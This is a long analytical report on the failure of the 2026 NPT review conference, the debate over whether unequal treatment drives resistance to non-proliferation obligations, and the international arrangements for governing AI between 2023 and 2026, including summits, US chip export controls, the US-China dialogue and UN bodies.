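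The sentence would have added nothing to Iran's obligations under Article II of the NPT, and Iran had made nearly the same promise in the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran objected that the text singled it out and did not mention the attacks on it. Diplomats speaking anonymously told Arms Control Today that the United States would not drop the sentence. After a finding of non-compliance and two wars, neither government was willing to return to the 2010 compromise, which had avoided criticising Iran by name.

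On the morning of 22 May, Viet told the conference that the draft could not achieve consensus and suspended the meeting for more talks. When it resumed at about five in the afternoon, he said he would not put the document forward. He could have tabled it and made the objectors speak up, but Elbahtimy explains that his choice of wording would have decided who objected: Iran would block the text if the sentence stayed, and the United States would block it if Viet removed it. Viet later said that he wanted to stay neutral. Rauf reports that China suggested withholding the draft, but neither Viet nor the United Nations account confirms this.

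His decision kept a final dispute out of the record, and several delegations thanked him for it. It also meant that no other government had to say whether it would have accepted the text. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) notes that many delegations criticised the draft in their closing remarks, so agreement on paragraph 15 might not have been enough.

### Who blamed whom

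The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft, and that Iran, "a prolific Treaty violator", had held the other members hostage. He called this "disgraceful and embarrassing" and suggested that review conferences might have lost their relevance. The draft was easy for the United States to accept because it contained the sentence Washington had demanded and few disarmament commitments. Rauf also quotes the delegation as saying that the NPT is "not the nuclear disarmament treaty", a claim that disregards Article VI.

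Iran's UN mission blamed "obstructionism by the United States and its allies", according to Fakti's *Iran* (2026). In the closing session, its delegate spoke of 168 students killed in their classrooms on 28 February and accused the United States and Israel of using the conference to distort the facts about Iran's programme. The anger is understandable, but inspectors were asking about undeclared nuclear material before the bombing began, and the attacks do not explain that material.

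Russia regretted that Viet had not put the text forward. Its delegate complained that a large group of delegations had come "for the sole purpose of settling political scores". Russia had apparently got the passages that embarrassed it most removed, and could present the remaining text as a compromise. China said that arms control does not operate "in a vacuum" and that national security conditions had shaped the result. Neither country cited its own growing arsenal as a reason for the failure.

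In its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Non-Aligned Movement had asked for work on non-proliferation to proceed in parallel with disarmament. RRI's *Indonesia Urges Nuclear Disarmament After NPT Deadlock* reports that in the closing session Indonesia, the movement's coordinator, criticised a double standard, arguing that states without nuclear weapons had strictly fulfilled their obligations while the nuclear-armed states had not. This is fair for most non-nuclear-weapon states, but the IAEA Board had found Iran, a member of the movement, in breach of its safeguards agreement.

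Ireland spoke for the New Agenda Coalition, which no longer included Sweden, and said the coalition would have expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", since many other states had shown considerable flexibility. The successive drafts support this complaint, because most of the deleted disarmament language had come from the non-nuclear-weapon states, which received little in exchange. But Ireland separately regretted that the draft did not include the IAEA's findings on Iran, so at least one coalition member saw omissions beyond disarmament.

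Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the Iran conflict, but adds that another dispute might have caused it if Iran had not. This seems the best reading, because the bracketed sentence stopped the conference on its last day, but earlier deletions had already left few governments with a reason to fight for the document. Elbahtimy observed "widespread indifference" even among the treaty's traditional supporters.

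### What three failures have damaged

Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed after the conference that members' legal obligations remained in force. The IAEA still inspects nuclear material, which requires no mandate from a review conference, and no member withdrew from the treaty because of the outcome. Chatham House points out that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. As in 2005, the failure also left earlier commitments in place, and the 2010 commitments are more useful to states that want disarmament than the text that nearly replaced them.

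The failures have damaged the parties' ability to decide anything together. Their last agreed document predates Russia's seizure of Zaporizhzhia, the attacks on Iran and the current debate about AI in nuclear command, so they have given no joint answer to any of these. Elbahtimy rejects the "self-soothing" argument that the treaty can do without such documents, because a treaty also depends on its members' continued acceptance and investment. There is no proof yet that the failures have made any government more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and wars and weakening alliances are stronger reasons to seek them than a missing document. But each failure makes it harder to persuade a doubtful government that the bargain still includes disarmament. Nakamitsu warned the five recognized nuclear-weapon states that it was "simply wrong" to expect others to keep their side regardless.

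Bad relations among the great powers need not prevent agreement. Chatham House cites the 1985 review conference, where the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus even though Cold War arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The 1985 document recorded that some states disagreed with the majority about a test ban. Delegates could do the same for an issue such as Iran, but only if the governments concerned preferred a record of their disagreement to no document at all.

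### The next review cycle

On the morning of 22 May the parties did agree on dates for the cycle that ends with the 2031 conference. Preparatory meetings will take place in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028, in Geneva in 2029 and in New York in 2030. The previous cycle lasted four years because the parties skipped the usual gap year to make up for the pandemic delay.

The Netherlands, speaking for 31 states, had proposed only two preparatory meetings and a conference in 2030. According to a transcript of the session (United Nations, 2026), it wanted to return to the original schedule, allow a year to prepare and improve continuity between the last meeting and the conference. Rauf suspects that the sponsors really wanted to shield NATO from scrutiny and weaken the ban treaty. He has a point about procedure, since the 1995 decision on the review process provides for three such meetings. But nothing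 in the transcript supports his claim about motives, and one of the sponsors, Malta, belongs to the ban treaty.

The final draft contained one modest reform, which would have required the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss their national reports with the other members. The third revision had gone further, providing for a separate session on each of the five at every review conference, with questions collected in advance. The final draft limited the discussions to the next cycle and moved them to a "private plenary", probably excluding civil society. After the draft failed, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China objected to taking one part out of the package. The five therefore have no new duty to answer questions about their arsenals when the parties next meet in 2028.

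## How far unequal treatment explains the resistance

Governments that refuse new inspection duties, or complain about a failed review conference, usually say that the NPT treats them unequally. It does, but a government can resent the inequality and still refuse new duties for another reason, such as protecting a centrifuge design or facing a hostile neighbour.

The complaint is about both the treaty's two classes of members and the conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states. The classes have not changed since 1968, so they cannot explain why the parties agreed on a final document at the review conferences in 2000 and 2010 but not in 2005 or 2015. The five promised to work towards disarmament and, in the view of many other members, have not kept that promise. Their conduct has varied, so researchers can ask whether other states cooperated more when it improved.

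There are several rival explanations:

- Governments withhold cooperation so that they can trade it for something later.
- They want to protect commercial secrets or keep a military option open.
- They are responding to a regional rival that has nuclear weapons or might acquire them.
- Officials defend a long-held position, or a small ministry has no staff to spare.

Ireland and other states had been calling for a non-proliferation treaty since the 1950s, while Washington and Moscow took longer to decide how much the spread of the bomb threatened them (Gibbons, 2021). The superpowers therefore did not impose the idea on everyone else. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted to ban the spread of these weapons, whatever they thought of the exemption for the five nuclear powers.

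### Whether disarmament wins cooperation

The "linkage hypothesis" is the claim that disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states makes others more willing to help with non-proliferation. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, sorted the arguments for and against it under five headings (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology). He worked out how each supposed cause would operate and what evidence would test it. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation.

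In his summary for policymakers, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (Belfer Center, 2013), Knopf argues that neither side's arguments hold in every case. Sceptics say that states seek the bomb because of regional rivals, but sometimes the rival is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, as China is for India. He concludes that disarmament and nonproliferation are probably linked, though the strength of the link varies from case to case. This reasoning shows only that the effect is not always zero, and Knopf expects it to be modest.

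He thinks the best reason to expect a link between unequal treatment and resistance comes from psychology. People who think someone has broken a bargain with them often react strongly, and may refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them. A government might likewise refuse the Additional Protocol even though it does not want its neighbours to build bombs. It is uncertain whether a foreign ministry behaves like an offended individual, since its decisions involve many people and can take years.

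Critics reply that the United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Cold War and got no visible increase in support. Knopf answers that other states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to policies that show an intention to keep them indefinitely. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always say that the cuts were the wrong kind of disarmament. Knopf does name one signal in advance, American ratification of the test-ban treaty. The Senate has never approved the treaty, so nobody knows how other states would respond.

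Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, argues instead that security, economic and political factors drive states' decisions, and that American nuclear posture explains little or nothing more. His disagreement with Knopf is limited, because Kroenig writes about what the United States does with its own weapons, while Knopf writes about whether others believe its promises and also thinks that other factors matter a great deal.

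Some critics also argue that few states acquired the bomb during the Cold War and more did so afterwards, while arsenals were shrinking (Demarest 2012, *Towards a Stronger Non-proliferation Regime?*). But Scheinman (2021) notes that the number of nuclear-armed states had not grown in thirty years, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired some. Either way, this number does little to explain why states that do not want the bomb refuse inspections.

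In *Why Do States That Oppose Nuclear Proliferation Resist New Nonproliferation Obligations?*, Grotto (2010) found near-consensus among scholars and policymakers that slow disarmament was largely to blame for the resistance. In his view, this consensus rests mainly on the argument that some governments refuse new duties because of what acceptance would symbolize, not because they fear a nuclear attack by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Grotto compared this argument with others and concluded that progress on disarmament may be necessary to win over some countries, but may not be enough if they still have security or economic objections to the measure itself.

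Barack Obama's first years in office provided a rough test. In Prague in April 2009, he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons and asked for stronger inspections. The following year the parties agreed on a final document, which they had failed to do in 2005, but they still described the Additional Protocol as each state's sovereign decision. Brazil and Argentina still refused it. Knopf and Grotto would expect this combination of a better atmosphere and few new obligations. But a single episode cannot settle the matter, and Obama had delivered only part of what he promised. In January 2012, Demarest wrote that progress on his agenda seemed slow.

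Governments have also resisted the IAEA where the division between the five and the rest matters much less. Hibbs points to the nuclear security summits of 2010 and 2012 and the ministerial meeting on nuclear safety after the 2011 Fukushima accident, where governments would not give the agency greater general authority to look into their civil programmes. The IAEA's members also froze its budget in real terms in 1985, and Demarest reports that Canada and most Western European governments later seemed to favour keeping the limit, although the protocol had given inspectors more work. These governments supported stronger inspections and did not object to the treaty's two classes of state, but they did not want to pay more.

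More recent research has not established which explanations are right. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, finds five explanations in the literature: national security, international pressure, global norms, the benefits a treaty offers, and domestic politics. He thinks several of these can operate together and that scholars need further analysis to decide between them.

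### Resistance to a nuclear hierarchy

Other scholars start from power. Ritchie and Egeland (2018), in *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, studied the humanitarian campaign that led to the ban treaty and treated it as resistance to a hierarchy. They borrowed four kinds of power from two theorists of international relations, Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall:

- Compulsory power is direct coercion, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.
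- Institutional power works through rules. The NPT makes the five states' weapons look legitimate and everyone else's illegitimate.
- Structural power comes from a privileged position. The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.
- Productive power shapes what people regard as common sense, for example the belief that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace since 1945.

Ritchie and Egeland argue that one kind of power often provokes resistance of another kind, whereas Barnett and Duvall expected the two to match. Colonial subjects, for example, often answered imperial coercion with art and literature. Supporters of the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty were politically weaker than the nuclear-armed states, so they shifted the debate from deterrence to human suffering and used the UN's institutions to write the treaty. Ritchie and Egeland also separate the grounds of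 resistance (what provokes it) from its ends (what it seeks to change) and its means. A state may thus object to the Security Council's privileges, try to weaken the legitimacy of nuclear weapons, and work through the General Assembly.

Diplomats often describe the existing nuclear order as a practical compromise between anarchy and rapid disarmament. Egeland (2021), in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, regards this idea as an ideology that has protected those who already hold power and narrowed what others think they can demand. Ritchie (2022), in *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*, objects that most explanations of the dispute over the ban treaty concentrate on the security environment. He places the dispute within a longer struggle over nuclear hegemony, meaning dominance that rests on accepted ideas as well as force.

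This work explains well why the campaigners chose humanitarian language and a forum without a veto, and why the five nuclear-weapon states fought so hard against a treaty that does not bind them. It is less good at explaining who resisted. Ireland, Norway and Japan have the same status under the NPT, but Ireland joined the ban treaty, Norway organised the first humanitarian conference and then dropped out, and Japan will not even observe the treaty's meetings. A study of one successful campaign also cannot show how often states accept a hierarchy without protest.

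### The four failed conferences

Non-nuclear-weapon states did not reject the review conferences' final documents in large numbers, which suggests that unequal treatment did not cause the conferences to fail.

| Conference | Issue that broke it | Who refused | Their class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Status of the 2000 promises; later, text on Iran, Israel and withdrawal | United States; Egypt and Iran | Nuclear-weapon state; non-nuclear-weapon states |
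| 2015 | Deadline for a conference on a Middle East zone | United States and United Kingdom; Canada | Nuclear-weapon states; umbrella state |
| 2022 | Passages on the Zaporizhzhia power plant | Russia | Nuclear-weapon state |
| 2026 | Sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons | United States, which would not drop it; Iran, which would not accept it | Nuclear-weapon state; non-nuclear-weapon state |

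The table lists only six of about 190 parties. Each of the four failures involved at least one nuclear-weapon state, and three involved the United States. The 2026 case is less clear-cut, since the American delegation said it was ready to accept the final draft, and Kimball stresses that no single state blocked consensus. But the United States would accept the draft only with the sentence that Iran rejected.

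Unequal treatment was central to two of the disputes. In 2005 the parties disagreed over whether the five nuclear-weapon states still had to honour their promises, and in 2015 over Israel's position outside the treaty. Both times, the United States resisted demands that came largely from non-nuclear-weapon states. The disputes of 2022 and 2026 arose from wars.

The failed review conferences may also hide resentment, because when a nuclear-weapon state refuses to agree, other states don't have to decide whether they would. Leading non-aligned states were ready to end the 2005 conference without a final document, and some states might have blocked the 2015 draft over disarmament if the United States had not objected first. Knox (2022), in *The World's Most Important Nuclear Treaty Faces New Threats, Familiar Failures*, calls Russia's refusal in 2022 "only part of the story".

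The consensus rule explains the pattern better than the grievances of either the nuclear or the non-nuclear states. Any government can block a document, and the five nuclear-weapon states lose very little by refusing, since they keep their arsenals whether or not the conference agrees. Inequality does more to explain why the drafts were weak. In 2026 the five agreed on almost nothing except removing specific disarmament commitments, and the other members could not make them restore these.

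### Which states accept the protocol and the ban treaty

Each explanation leads one to expect a different pattern of membership.

| Explanation | Additional Protocol | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Most states without the bomb should refuse. About three-quarters have accepted. | Most should join, including allies of nuclear-armed states. No umbrella state has. |
| Bargaining | States with something to trade should refuse. This fits Iran and perhaps Saudi Arabia. | States should ask a price for joining. There is no clear case. |
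| Protecting options | States with advanced nuclear industries should refuse. Brazil does, but Japan and Canada accepted. | States that rely on nuclear weapons should stay out. All 42 have. |
| Regional rival | Refusals should cluster around rivalries. This fits Egypt, Syria and Argentina, but the United Arab Emirates accepted. | States with a nuclear-armed rival should stay out. The Philippines and Vietnam joined despite their disputes with China. |
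| Domestic and bureaucratic interests | Small states should be slow, and some ministries should dig in. Both happen. | Small states should sign long before they ratify. Many have. |

#### The protocol

Every non-nuclear-weapon state faces the same unequal treaty, so inequality alone cannot explain why Indonesia accepted the protocol and Egypt did not. The timing does not clearly support the argument about broken promises either. More than a hundred protocols had taken effect by March 2011, even though the United States disowned some of the commitments made in 2000 in the same period. Adoption slowed later, as arms control was breaking down, but by then most of the willing states had joined.

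Most of the remaining states have little nuclear activity, and their delay is most likely due to a lack of staff or interest. Hibbs reports that Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States set up programmes to help governments prepare their declarations. Such help would achieve little if resentment were the main obstacle.

The few determined opponents with significant programmes need other explanations, and no single one covers them all. Regional rivalry comes closest, since Egypt and Syria pointed to Israel and Argentina waited for Brazil. It fits less well for Brazil, where centrifuges were at issue, and for Iran, which used inspections as leverage. Hibbs also blames long-serving officials who "own" the issue, and he expected some countries to change course only after those officials left.

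The Non-Aligned Movement's statements make the opposition look broader than it is. Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2012) found in *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement* that a small group of members has tended to dominate the movement's nuclear policy. They drew on a larger research project and on their own experience in the delegations of states that observe the movement. The movement accounts for more than two-thirds of the NPT's members, according to Middlebury's *New Book from CNS's Bill Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova Highlights Nuclear Policies*, so a few active governments can speak in the name of a large majority.

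#### The ban treaty

Whether a state relies on nuclear weapons for its defence predicts its attitude to the ban treaty far better than its legal status under the NPT does. Nearly all the states that rely on them oppose the treaty, and Norwegian People's Aid counts hardly any other opponents. Most of the states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons have the same NPT rights and duties as Austria and Mexico, which support the ban. American pressure may explain some of these allies' opposition, but its effect is hard to separate from that of security concerns, because the states most exposed to the pressure also want American protection.

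Among the many states that can join the ban treaty without giving up much, regional habits influence views on disarmament. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* used computer analysis of texts to compare the positions of participants in the treaty's 2022 and 2023 meetings. Some treated disarmament mainly as a security problem, others as a humanitarian and emancipatory cause. Membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, particularly in Latin America or Africa, had a statistically significant effect on their positions. The study shows that the treaty's supporters did not all share one grievance, but it does not explain why some governments stayed away, because it compares only those that attended.

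Statistical research on membership finds that pressure from other states in its region makes a government more likely to commit to the ban. The pressure works only if the government has already accepted other non-proliferation commitments and does not believe joining would weaken its security.

Economic interests also affected the treaty's content. Some Western governments and campaigners wanted to ban every use of nuclear technology. Futter and Samuel argue that many disarmament supporters in the developing world would not have accepted this, and that the treaty would have been impossible without protection for peaceful nuclear energy. These states wanted equality in giving up weapons, but they also wanted to keep the benefits the NPT had promised them.

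The states that refused inspections and the states that support the ban overlap less than they should if the same resentment had led to both. About two-thirds of the ban treaty's parties had an Additional Protocol in 2021, only slightly below the share among non-nuclear-weapon states generally in 2025. Hibbs named six states with significant nuclear activities that lacked a protocol in 2012: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. Of these, only Venezuela had joined the ban treaty by the end of 2025.

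### Resentment as a motive and as a justification

Resentment is a motive, rather than only a justification, if a government would behave differently once others had dealt with its complaint. Nobody can observe this directly, but useful clues include whether officials say the same thing in private, whether the policy changes with the grievance or with something else, and whether the government applies its principle even when doing so harms its own interests.

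Argentina publicly calls the protocol unnecessary, but its officials have privately worried about Brazil's refusal to accept it. Hibbs adds that these officials generally trusted Brazil's democracy to restrain the country, but thought the protocol would give them greater assurance. Iran's policy on inspections changed with sanctions and the collapse of agreements, not with progress on disarmament. In both cases, the argument about discrimination looks mainly like a justification.

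Cuba and Mexico complained about new burdens, and their resentment may well have been sincere, but both later accepted the protocol. Venezuela is the best candidate for a refusal based on protest alone, though a country with so little to inspect loses little by protesting.

Brazil is harder to classify. In 1991 it accepted thorough inspections by Argentina on equal terms while still rejecting the NPT as discriminatory, which suggests that equality mattered to it. But Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, when the treaty was no more equal than before, and it now has valuable centrifuges to protect. Egypt's complaint about Israel has been consistent for decades and concerns a real danger. But Egypt has had undeclared nuclear activities in the past, and no government that wants Egypt's signature can make Israel disarm.

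Even when it serves as a justification, the language of discrimination allows governments with very different interests to support one text, and it helps a state such as Iran present its own dispute as everyone's. Restrictions imposed by others add to this shared anger. *Nuclear Collisions*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes "bitter resentment" of tighter export controls.

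This suggests a more limited case for disarmament. Demarest quotes the former American senator Sam Nunn, who did not expect American disarmament to inspire Iran or North Korea but thought it would make many other nations willing to join in firm action against the spread of nuclear weapons. On this argument, keeping old promises would deprive the most determined holdouts of sympathy without changing their minds. The 2010 conference offers slight support, since Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates broke with the other developing countries over the protocol.

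### Why resentful members stay

Almost all members of the NPT have tolerated its inequality rather than leave. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and it wanted nuclear weapons of its own. Most governments do not want them and benefit from their neighbours' promise not to build any, so leaving would make them less secure and gain them nothing.

The European Leadership Network rejects both the recurring predictions that the NPT will collapse and the belief that nuclear restraint is a painful sacrifice. It notes that several governments were intensely hostile to the treaty in the 1960s, citing the West German minister Franz Josef Strauss as an example. West Germany still joined and stayed. This weakens the claim that non-nuclear-weapon states are owed disarmament in return for a great loss, but the promise made by the five nuclear-weapon states still stands.

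The more serious dangers to the treaty have little to do with resentment. A new nuclear-armed state could prompt its neighbours to seek nuclear weapons too, a major power could turn against the treaty, or the leading states could stop enforcing its rules. *Durable institution under fire?* warns that the rise of China and the resurgence of Russia may strain the treaty in new ways, because it has so far operated in a world led by one or two superpowers. For most of that time, Washington and Moscow agreed that other countries should not have nuclear weapons, even when they agreed on little else.

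## International AI rules and the states left out of them, 2023–2026

The great powers have not negotiated an AI treaty like the NPT. As of early December 2026, no agreement among them limited what anyone may build, provided for inspections or sorted states into legal classes. They had made voluntary declarations, and the United States controlled exports of the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. A state can therefore lose out by having no seat where governments and companies discuss the rules, or by being unable to buy the technology.

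The Council of Europe and the European Union have both made binding rules on AI. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature, and the United States signed it. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets each government decide how to apply the duties to private companies. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, though those companies' governments had no vote on it. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

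In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reported that the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) had signed an agreement setting uniform rules for AI. This is doubtful because APEC works through non-binding commitments, and because President Trump told its leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

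The leading powers' own arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Who wrote it | Who is bound | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Host governments and their guests | Nobody; the declarations are voluntary | At first, most developing countries |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process, since 2023 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Nobody; companies choose whether to report | Most other states |
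| Chip export controls, since 2022 | United States | Exporters, under American law | China and other rivals; many other buyers depend on licences |
| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | United States and its partners | Nobody; the declaration is non-binding | China and everyone else who has not signed |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | The two governments, politically | All other states |
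| White House accord, September 2026 | White House and six companies | Nobody; the accord is voluntary | All foreign governments |

### The summits and the G7

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments and the EU endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China, India and Brazil took part, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states that did. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

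France invited more participants to the Paris summit in February 2025 and broadened the agenda. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, credits India with showing how those countries' priorities can enter global discussions. It wants the UN to build on the summit's momentum.

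A government that misses a summit loses knowledge and contacts but no legal rights, because the results are not binding. After the Bletchley summit, several governments created institutes to test advanced models, and in November 2024 ten founding members, including the EU, formed a network to share methods. Kenya was the only African member. A government without such an institute has to rely on what companies publish about their own models.

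The G7 wrote principles and a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 under its Hiroshima AI Process, named after the city that hosted that year's summit. Companies can report publicly on how they follow the code. Officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian, France, that June. Tanner and colleagues report that France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. Several chief executives discussed AI regulation directly with the G7's leaders, an opportunity most governments did not have.

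### American chip controls

The nearest thing to the NPT's classes was a rule that the US Commerce Department published in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
- Well over a hundred other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips until the end of 2027. India, Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Poland were in this group. A government that accepted American security terms could double its limit, and small orders did not count towards it.
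- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.

A country with 50,000 chips could run existing models for many users but could hardly have trained one to compete with the best American models, since xAI alone had 100,000 chips in one data centre in Memphis by the end of 2024. Poland, a NATO member, objected to being put in the second tier.

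On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Older controls, including those aimed at China, stayed in place. The administration preferred to negotiate with individual buyers, and that same week Trump announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

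The chip rule was harsher than the NPT in one respect, because the US government assigned countries to tiers without their consent, whereas non-nuclear-weapon states signed the treaty that put them in the lower class. However, Washington could also move a country up or drop the whole scheme within months, while no state can become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT without an amendment. Withdrawing the rule removed the formal ranking, but buyers outside the circle of close allies still need Washington's goodwill.

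China faces the tightest limits of any large economy. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "many years behind".

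Washington also offers partners a place in its supply chains. Pax Silica, an initiative the State Department launched in December 2025, covers chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The department has offered three grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments, with a pilot in Panama's ports. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July doubted that members would gain much, since the initiative had no public plan. Joining had not assured many signatories that they could still count on American models, which was their main concern after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

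### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements used nearly identical sentences but different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and China's State Council calling it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

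The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the purpose in a speech on 10 November. He expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is far weaker, because a commander could approve an operation and let software choose each target. It would also add little to current practice, since no government is known to let a machine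 start a war. Neither version includes a way for one side to check the other's compliance.

Other governments, including America's allies, have no part in this dialogue. They do not hear what the two sides learn about testing, and they are not entitled to a warning through the incident channel. They may still benefit if the two countries avoid an accident or a misread signal.

### The White House accord

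Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it that day as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The signatories produce or supply many of the models used outside the United States, yet no foreign government took part. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta has no role in choosing the auditor, though Congress and the American public have none either, and outsiders lose little by being excluded from a voluntary promise. Early access to models is a more valuable privilege. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, developers can choose to give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before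 release. Other governments that rely on those models would have less time to prepare for the cyberattacks the models might make possible.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI.

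The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that the UN convened all 193 member states, but the UN's page on the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

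The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary, but delegates did not negotiate rules. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four "areas of emerging convergence": AI has great promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access; wide gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit; governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Hardly any state would dispute these points, and none of them prohibits a government or company from doing anything.

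The panel's preliminary report, presented at the same meeting, gave the outsiders better evidence for their case. It found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also attributed the divide between countries to differences in access and in influence over how AI develops. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

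The second dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that the dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, while the panel has three years. Some called the Geneva meeting the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, and others found it abstract.

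### Who leads the wider forums

Several other groups speak for countries outside the leading powers' arrangements, but some of them include a leading power or depend on one.

| Forum | Participants | Position of the leading AI powers |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 African states | None is a member |
| Group of 77 and China | More than 130 developing countries | China joins its statements |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | China is a founding member |
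| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories by November 2026 | China proposed it and hosts it |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Both can take part |

Only the African Union is strictly a forum of outsiders. In July 2024, its ministers endorsed a non-binding continental AI strategy to guide national policies. It calls on governments to develop skills, data and infrastructure, attract investment, reduce risks and cooperate.

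In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. At the group's 2026 summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed a shared cloud platform and a BRICS community for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. These could make members less dependent on American companies, but many would come to depend on Chinese ones.

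#### China's organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

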